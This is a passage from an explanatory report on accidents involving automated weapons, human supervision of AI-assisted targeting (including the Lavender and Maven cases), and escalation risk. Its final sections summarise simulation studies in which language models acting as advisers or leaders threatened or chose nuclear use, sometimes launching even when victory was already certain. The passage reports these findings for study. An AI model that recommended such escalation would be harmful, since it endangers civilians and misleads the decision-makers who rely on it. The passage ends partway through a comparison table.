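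According to normal accident theory, as researchers call this view, safeguards can also cause accidents, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others. The Patriot standby rule is one example, and a false alarm in 1979 is another. American warning computers reported a large Soviet nuclear attack after training data entered the system during a brief circuit failure.

Supporters of high reliability theory are more optimistic. They point to organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, including air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. They credit continual training, close attention to small failures and a willingness to let experienced staff depart from procedure. On this view, the Gettysburg's crew needed more practice with the rest of the group. One official complained to investigators that they had never had the chance to find out what did not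 work and try something else.

Yet that accident happened in a carrier strike group, and carriers are among the examples most often used to support the theory. Ding's explanation is that much of the research on military organizations covered operations outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with the need to shoot first. Waiting might have made the captain of the Vincennes less likely to fire at the wrong aircraft, but it would have put his ship in more danger if the contact was hostile.

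Both theories are hard to refute because, after an accident, Perrow's followers can usually find an interaction that nobody expected, and supporters of high reliability theory can usually find a crew that should have trained more. The theories are more useful for suggesting where to look than for predicting which system will fail.

In 2016, drawing mainly on Perrow, UNIDIR warned that hidden interactions could create feedback loops that operators do not see. Its example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant worked. A person added as a safeguard may therefore fail if they misunderstand what the machine is doing.

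The air-defence cases support the first half of this warning. Crews overlooked interactions, such as the one between automatic mode and the order to make launchers ready. None of the five cases contains a demonstrated amplifying loop, but one was unlikely to appear in them. A fast loop needs an opponent that can respond within seconds, and each target was either a piloted aircraft or a missile already in flight.

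### Faults that began years earlier

Ding argues that both theories concentrate too much on what happens after a military has received a system. Many decisions that affect safety come much earlier, when officials write the requirements and a contractor designs the software. In the traditional "waterfall" method, these stages follow a fixed order, and the people who will operate the system see it only near the end.

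This can cause accidents in three ways. Designers may produce displays that are hard to use in combat, and they may not learn how crews will really operate the system, as at Dhahran. By the time operators report a fault, it may also be too expensive to correct. Patriot's problems with telling friendly aircraft from enemies had shown up in training exercises before the 2003 shoot-downs, and a Pentagon task force said it was puzzled that nobody had made a serious effort to fix them.

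Accident investigators rarely trace causes back that far. The official report on the Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Ding suggests that the military officers who usually sit on investigation boards are reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials.

He also describes a success during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when flight-planning software struggled as the number of flights grew. Its developers, an Air Force team called Kessel Run, worked closely with users and made several repairs within 12 hours. But the evacuation lasted only 17 days, and the software did not control weapons. The Gettysburg case gives some further support, because a software problem affecting many ships got urgent attention only after months of combat.

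The evidence shows that procurement contributed to these accidents, but not how much it raised the risk. All of Ding's cases are American, and he chose well-known accidents instead of comparing all systems built by each method. Patriot and Aegis also worked correctly on many occasions despite their development history.

### Does the wider targeting process keep the risk low?

Lewis argues that critics are too alarmed because they picture a weapon acting alone, whereas armed forces use weapons within a larger process. Commanders set goals and rules of engagement, planners choose where and when to use force, lawyers review weapons, and analysts study the results. An error in one part of this process need not lead to a wrongful attack if another part catches it.

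His best evidence comes from Afghanistan. Analysts examined several hundred incidents in which international forces had harmed civilians and identified the main causes for different kinds of operation. Commanders changed their guidance and planned more carefully, which reduced the number of decisions that soldiers had to make under pressure. For example, they positioned snipers in advance so that troops would have less need of artillery or bombs. Civilian casualties caused by these forces fell.

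This was a damping feedback loop, in which information about harm led to changes that reduced it, but it worked over months. In the air-defence cases, people had minutes or less, and the wider process sometimes added to the confusion. Before the Gettysburg accident, for instance, planners had not sent the air-defence plan to every unit involved. The process works best when people have time to use it and the information it provides is sound.

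Lewis's conclusion that risks are low applies only to common public fears, including that AI will destroy humanity or that nobody will be accountable for what a weapon does. He describes attacks on civilians and friendly forces as "serious and immediate" risks of military AI, and cites the F/A-18 shoot-down as an example of overconfidence in a system. His paper is therefore not evidence that accidents are unlikely. Part of his reasoning is also out of date, because he assumed in 2018 that military AI would consist of tools for single tasks. General-purpose language models and AI agents have since come into wide use.

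His point about comparison is fair, however, because people without AI also misidentify targets, and software that reduced those errors could save lives. Judging a system means asking whether it causes more harm than the alternative in the same circumstances, which requires an accident rate for each.

### Why is there no accident rate?

The public record on AI-guided drones and AI-assisted targeting consists mostly of allegations and of claims by manufacturers and armed forces. No government appears to have published an investigation of a failure involving these systems in 2025 or 2026 that is nearly as detailed as the Vincennes or Gettysburg inquiries. In a well-known allegation from 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's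 description of the program. Outsiders cannot check the figure without knowing which cases the officers reviewed and what they counted as an error.

Official accounts may be incomplete or wrong at first. Crowe initially told the public that Flight 655 was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation contradicted both claims. The Navy released its Gettysburg findings almost a year after the accident and removed many conclusions from the public version. Some details had already appeared on social media, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent a repeat.

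An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of opportunities for one, and both figures are usually missing. Accidents are undercounted if some go unnoticed. This is more likely when a drone mistakenly kills a civilian, who cannot report it, than when a friendly ship fires on a pilot, who can complain by radio. Near misses can also easily go unrecorded. Hawley mentions reports that Patriot nearly hit friendly aircraft in 1991, but these were only anecdotes.

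The choice of denominator can change the result enormously, as Patriot's record in 2003 shows:

| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft shot down, per engagement (Hawley) | 2 ÷ 11 | 18% |
| Friendly-fire incidents, including the F-16, per engagement (Ding) | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| Friendly aircraft shot down, per sortie in the first 30 days | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 0.005% |

The first two rates measure how often an engagement involved the wrong target. The third is closer to a pilot's risk on one flight, but it still understates the risk for pilots who flew near a Patriot unit, because many of the 41,000 sorties probably did not. A fair rate would count only flights within range of a unit that was switched on, and the number of those flights is not public. For the Red Sea, Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces between October 2023 and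 the accident, but not how often ships tracked a friendly aircraft and correctly held fire.

Armed forces can calculate useful rates when they keep the right records. Lewis reports that analysts in Afghanistan found drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties in the conditions there. To do the same for an automated weapon, a military would have to record every use, investigate who was hit, and log each time the system proposed a target and a person rejected it.

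## Can a human supervisor notice a failure and stop it in time?

The supervisor of an automated weapon can stop a failure only after it shows on a screen or in the outside world. The supervisor then has to notice it, understand what is going wrong and decide what to do, and the command has to reach the weapon and take effect. Each step takes time, and the weapon keeps operating until the last one is complete.

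Getting through the early steps quickly does not guarantee the rest, as the Gettysburg's late ceasefire order showed.

### How much harm can a weapon do before it stops?

Scharre's idea of damage potential combines this delay with the weapon's attack speed, ammunition, reach and hazard. Hazard depends on both the weapon's armament and its targets. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and one that attacks people is more dangerous to civilians than one that attacks only radars.

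Suppose a launcher with 16 missiles begins firing at friendly aircraft, one missile every five seconds. The mistake becomes visible only when the first missile reaches its target, 15 seconds after launch. The supervisor then needs five seconds to notice the mistake, ten to understand it and five to decide what to do. The command takes effect five seconds later, 40 seconds after the first launch.

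*missiles fired ≈ time to correction ÷ time between shots*

The launcher fires about eight missiles, half its load, before it stops. If it fired every 2.5 seconds, it would launch its last missile after 37.5 seconds, and the order to stop would have no effect. The same supervisor would stop it after only two missiles if it fired every 20 seconds.

Identical launchers probably share the fault. If ten of them fail together and one command stops them all after 40 seconds, they will have fired about 80 of their 160 missiles. If the supervisor has to stop them one at a time, and each one after the first takes another five seconds, they will have fired about 124. Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side because of a shared software error, an enemy hack or an unforeseen interaction.

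Scharre argues that requiring a person to approve each attack creates a natural fail-safe, because the operator can see one result before allowing the next shot. This works only if the result arrives before the operator has to decide on the next shot. If a missile takes 15 seconds to reach its target, an operator who approves a shot every five seconds has launched three missiles before seeing what the first one hit.

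Scharre makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A brake and steering wheel add real protection in a slow car with an attentive driver, but in dense traffic at highway speed they give an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control". Even a good supervisor may learn of a failure only after it has happened, so he values human supervision mainly for limiting the damage.

The launcher example also assumes that nobody shoots back. If an opponent's automated forces respond, the supervisor's command stops only one side.

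### Why do supervisors miss failures?

People find it hard to stay alert for rare events, and a reliable machine rarely fails. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. A fairly good supervisor rejects eight of those ten, but also rejects 5% of the 990 correct ones, or about 50, so only eight of about 58 rejections are justified. A supervisor who learns from experience that most of their rejections are mistaken has a sensible reason to object less often, and will then miss more of the real errors.

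A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people wrongly relied on automation more often when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain. The system and supervisor together may still be safer, but a military cannot assume that the supervisor will catch the same share of errors as before.

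In other failures, which researchers call automation surprises, a machine behaves in a way that its operators did not expect and cannot explain. Scharre's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots identified the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds. The aircraft was flying normally and there was no emergency, but they then made a series of errors that caused it to stall, and they misread its behaviour throughout. Scharre attributes this partly to a poor interface and to automated processes whose workings were hidden from the pilots.

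The Air France pilots noticed the problem quickly and had time to deal with it, but they lacked an accurate picture of what the aircraft was doing. The operator of an automated weapon may have the same difficulty when the weapon hands back control, because the operator has to take over just as something unusual happens, often after a long period of doing little.

A slow feedback loop can also escape notice because no single moment looks wrong. In the earlier example of the drone over two districts, the first district's share of detections rises from 60% to 64% on the first day and to 67% on the second. An analyst who compares each day with the day before sees only a small change, and a replacement who arrives after ten days may take the share of 80% for normal.

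Errors can also increase too slowly for a supervisor to notice. Suppose an analyst reviews 50 recommendations a day, and the share that are wrong rises from 10% to 15% over ten weeks. The daily average rises from 5 errors to 7.5, or by a quarter of an error each week, while chance alone typically moves the daily count up or down by about two. Even an analyst who recognised every error would need to keep records for weeks to detect the trend, so having plenty of time to intervene helps little if people only examine recommendations one by one.

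### What do experiments on automation bias show?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries accepted a machine's advice about targets. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice images with feedback, they judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst on their team, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

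People with the least familiarity with AI had an estimated 19% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

However, changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. Participants also identified only 53% of the practice images correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by following advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who follows it when they shouldn't.

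In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

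The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases, respectively.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets got 77% of the practice images right, against 52% for the public. The public also took the survey in 2022, before AI tools became so common.

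The study also reports how often participants rejected correct AI advice, but these figures may be too high. The reported rates are 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public, which would make unjustified distrust, or algorithm aversion, much more common than automation bias. The design should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice among the cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

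Unjustified distrust of an automated system can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example, writing that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The official investigation supports only the narrower claim that the ship's sensors correctly showed the aircraft climbing.

Both aircraft experiments probably differ from real supervision in important ways. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst may see the machine's recommendation first and never form an independent view. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to reproduce the boredom of a long watch. The survey could also measure only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, but a weapon's supervisor must also avoid errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

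### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most disputed account of human review in a real war is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Israel's Lavender program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war, and that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind its choices. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

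In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a later +972 Magazine podcast, Abraham said that Lavender scored each of Gaza's more than two million people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The army then chose a threshold and treated everyone above it as a member. Abraham said that for many months officers checking an identification had to verify only the target's sex, although they also estimated how many civilians a strike would kill.

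One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours. A 20-second check would catch a woman whom the program had marked, but it would miss most of the likely mistakes, such as a man with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

According to Ynetnews, sources said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a random sample and finding that the system was 90% accurate. If that rate held for Lavender's whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths.

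The Israeli army, the IDF, rejected the description in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions.

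Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. A directive requiring an independent check does not establish how analysts carried it out under pressure, and one officer's account of taking 20 seconds may not reflect what others did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

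Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide, such as the 20-second claim, were probably incorrect, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had decided to accept. If tired or trusting officers overlooked errors, better training could help. But if commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, more careful officers following the same rules might have approved many of the same strikes.

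Other testimony supports the idea that the army's procedures changed. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports what intelligence sources told the Guardian. They said that before October 2023, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign off on it, but that afterwards their superiors constantly demanded more targets. One source claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human", apart from providing a stamp of approval.

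In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that focusing on individual approvals misses the larger harm. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. That was more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. He writes that each decision might look defensible on its own, but that together they killed people on an enormous scale. His essay is a political argument, and it attributes to AI an expansion that the government also wanted and ordered. But his point about supervision does not depend on his view of the government's motives. An officer who reviews one name at a time cannot easily judge the total, just as an analyst who reads one day's detections may not see where the drone has stopped flying.

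In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

### What is known about human review in 2026?

The United States reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System in its 2026 war against Iran. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. In earlier work, a team of 20 using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the reduction in staff may be in routine work such as copying data between systems, but it could also mean that fewer people see each target and have a chance to object.

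Getting information faster does not necessarily shorten the review. If software finds a target in two minutes instead of two hours, commanders could use the time saved to check that target or to attack more targets. Public accounts of the war do not appear to include the figures that would show which they did, such as how long reviewers spent on each recommendation and what share they rejected.

A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has made the question more urgent. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an outside expert's interpretation and does not establish whether AI helped to select the school or how anyone reviewed the target. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may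 not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, known as Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

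If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was to judge the people in it a threat, and a person was responsible for that. A supervisor who checks only whether the machine has detected the right kind of object may therefore approve an attack on the wrong people.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia reduced harm, and reported that civilian harm increased after its introduction. This does not show that AI caused the increase, because US policy on strikes also changed. But the findings count against the claim that AI-assisted targeting had already proved safer.

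### What could make supervision work better?

Training is the usual solution proposed, and the West Point results give it some support. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people who knew more about AI tended to use it better. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of correct decisions after AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But people with moderate familiarity relied on AI the most, so a short introductory course could conceivably make automation bias worse. Neither study tested this by following the same people before and after training.

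The main evidence on interface design comes from outside the military. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the machine's answer independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, especially with users who know little about AI. A targeting program could encourage independent judgement by hiding its recommendation until the analyst has recorded their own. Simpler changes can help too, such as the altitude indicator an engineer wanted for Aegis.

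Slower approval gives people more time for each recommendation only if someone also limits the number of recommendations. Twenty reviewers working eight hours each have 9,600 minutes a day, which allows 20 minutes for each of 480 recommendations but only two minutes for each of 4,800. The aircraft experiments are weak evidence for allowing more time. In the nine-country study, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both greater time pressure and a more obscured view of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Slowing approval would not work against an incoming missile, so a ship may have to rely on automatic cut-offs to limit mistakes.

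A dissenting check gives one person the job of looking for reasons not to attack. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors, and they miss them independently, both will miss only 4%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, the figure stays close to 20%. Independence therefore matters more than the number of reviewers. Sources told the Guardian that an older Israeli procedure involved several people and a lawyer. This shows that an army can organise such checks in wartime conditions less intense than those after October 2023, but not how many errors the checks caught.

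A military could measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting recommendations it knows are wrong, with a safeguard so that nobody acts on them. If reviewers reject 15 out of 20, they are missing about a quarter of errors of that kind. Planted errors would also give reviewers something to find, which might keep them more alert. The 2016 review supports this indirectly, since it found that people relied less blindly on automation whose accuracy varied. The method works only for mistakes that somebody has thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes.

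## Do automation and AI advice make escalation more likely?

Even if supervisors catch most errors, the other side's response also affects whether an incident becomes a larger conflict. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope, such as a move from warnings to air strikes, or from fighting on one border to fighting on several.

Automation could lead to escalation in three ways. Machines may act so fast that an exchange grows before anyone can interrupt it, as in the flash war argument. Leaders may misread a machine's action, for example by taking a drone's navigation fault for a deliberate intrusion. Or people may keep control of every weapon but follow advice from software that recommends force too readily. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent another, since slowing down a weapon does not help a president who has a week to decide and gets bad advice.

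### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

In a wargame, people make the decisions of commanders or leaders in an invented conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, describes a wargame in which the forces included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

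The players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to show resolve and commitment. A government that sets its air defences to fire automatically tells its opponent that nobody will hesitate, but it also removes the person who might recognise an accident. The opponent can't see a software setting, so it has to believe an announcement or guess from how the weapons behave, and it may conclude that an attack is coming. If it then switches its own defences to automatic, both sides have shortened the delay in the loop even though neither has fired.

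*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. That reduced control also makes an accident harder to stop.

Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Suppose a warship switches off its targeting radar to show that it does not want a fight. A human captain may understand the gesture, but a program that classifies ships by their radar signals may register only that the signal has stopped.

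One wargame can show that a chain of events is plausible, but not how often it would happen. The organisers of any wargame also decide how quickly the simulated weapons act and what triggers them, so a result about speed depends partly on their assumptions. The finding that players used autonomy as a signal depends less on those assumptions, because the players came up with the idea themselves. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios.

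### Does losing a drone provoke less retaliation?

Uncrewed aircraft may make one kind of escalation less likely. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran the same wargame seven times with 28 people who had military experience. Teams of three to five acted as American military planners and had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four randomly chosen teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

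None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes. They proposed steps such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights, or moving the flights away from the border. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, although two of them worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation.

The split is unlikely to be chance, even though seven games is a very small sample. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also reports that a survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

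Real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than a strike. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

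These findings apply to the side that loses the aircraft. If a drone kills soldiers by mistake, their government has lost people, just as it would have if the aircraft had carried a crew. The games also involved remotely piloted aircraft, so they did not test how people respond to a machine that makes its own decisions. And because the teams responded to a script rather than a live opponent, the games showed that one response was weaker, but not how the whole exchange would have gone.

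Leaders may also use drones more freely because no crew is at risk. Suppose a country flies five times as many missions with drones as it would with crewed aircraft, each mission is equally likely to end in a shoot-down, and losing a drone is a quarter as likely to lead to strikes as losing a crewed aircraft. Strikes would then be 25% more frequent (5 × 0.25 = 1.25). Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones can make the first use of force more likely, and that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response.

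### Language models as advisers

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. But a language model could influence the assessments and options that reach those people. James Johnson, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, argues that decision-support tools will be destabilising if they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

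The first experiments on this question used models that are now old. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their answers. According to Payne, the models also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. The study is important because it compares models with people, which most later studies do not. But its models are several generations old, and it did not include nuclear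 options.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

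The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action an escalation score, which the models did not see. Complete surrender scored −95, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached level 450 or higher, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. But two of the levels above 450 (850 and 950) are only threats or preparations, so a side could pass 450 without using a weapon. The 95% is therefore an upper limit on the share of games that involved a nuclear strike. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats instead, while AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that the models "reached for the nuclear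 trigger" 95% of the time.

All-out nuclear war (level 1,000) was much rarer, and models reached it only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower nuclear level and a random accident in the simulation raised it to 1,000.

Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. Their mildest action was returning to their starting positions, which they did in about 7% of choices.

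GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its median peak escalation level was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. In one game, it mostly held back for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, predicted from this pattern that it would stay below the nuclear level. On turn 19, with time running out, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

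### How much do the rules and prompts matter?

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side with the higher level generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that predicted its opponent would choose 100 could gain by choosing a higher number. If both sides do this, each tries to exceed the other, so the rules push the loop gain above 1. The models did not receive the numbers, but they received the change in territory after each turn.

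Another rule favoured nuclear use over threats. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, the scoring counted threats at 850 and 950 as only 350. Payne wanted to stop players from winning territory with empty threats, but the rule also made threats more valuable after a strike.

The accident rule added to the escalation. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally rising by one to three steps, and only the side that took the action knew the rise was accidental. At 10% per action, a game with 20 such actions has an 88% chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of Payne's games.

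The wording of the scenarios also pushed the models towards force. In one, the models read that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent, that failure to act first meant certain destruction, and that success required decisive nuclear action. This scenario had a deadline and the calmer ones did not, so the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour may have come partly from the wording rather than the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

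*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found much less escalation with different rules. The AI players represented two nuclear powers in a border dispute and could write their own moves and set their own aims. They found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game ended in nuclear strikes only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

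League and Dawson suggest that the goals of a game may matter more than the model's own tendencies, but stress that a few runs of each version cannot settle this. If a version ran three times without a nuclear strike, the true rate of strikes could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05). They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and whether the model chooses its moves freely or from a fixed list.

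Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that models learn from texts that contain a great deal about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely become training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between models show how models behave, not how human leaders would. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to forecast a human crisis, but a military that wants a model as an adviser does need to know how the model behaves.

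### What did later studies find?

Two studies from August 2026 help to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game between two fictional nations. Each model advised the only nation with nuclear weapons, and its instructions said that the leadership expected to win. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model played three scenarios in four languages, 30 times per combination, for a total of 3,240 runs across all models.

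The models behaved very differently even with the same prompt. In English, in the scenario where their side was already certain to win without a launch, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53%. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched every time. League and Dawson's explanation can't fully account for these differences, because every model had the same goal.

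Yet the prompt could also change one model's answer almost completely. In Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate in this scenario fell from 40% to zero. Touchent then gave the model an English prompt and specified which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. A staff officer who added a seemingly harmless instruction about language could therefore change the recommendation without knowing it.

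Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test with scenarios involving real countries. They gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

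No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, and the combined share of threats and use ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random picks would have been nuclear 40% of the time. The models therefore chose nuclear options less often than chance, but without human answers to the same questions, it is unclear whether they were more or less restrained than experts.

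How often the models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on the country they advised, averaging 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

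The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five on a certain question, and five officers ask it separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation (1 − 0.8^5). If the staff pass only that answer to the commander, the advice will look more aggressive than the model usually is. More consistent models were not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

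GPT-5.2 took part in all three tests, which makes the effect of their design easy to see:

| Study | The model's task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Play a crisis of up to 40 turns against another model | Reached level 450 or more in 64% of games, but never chose all-out nuclear war |
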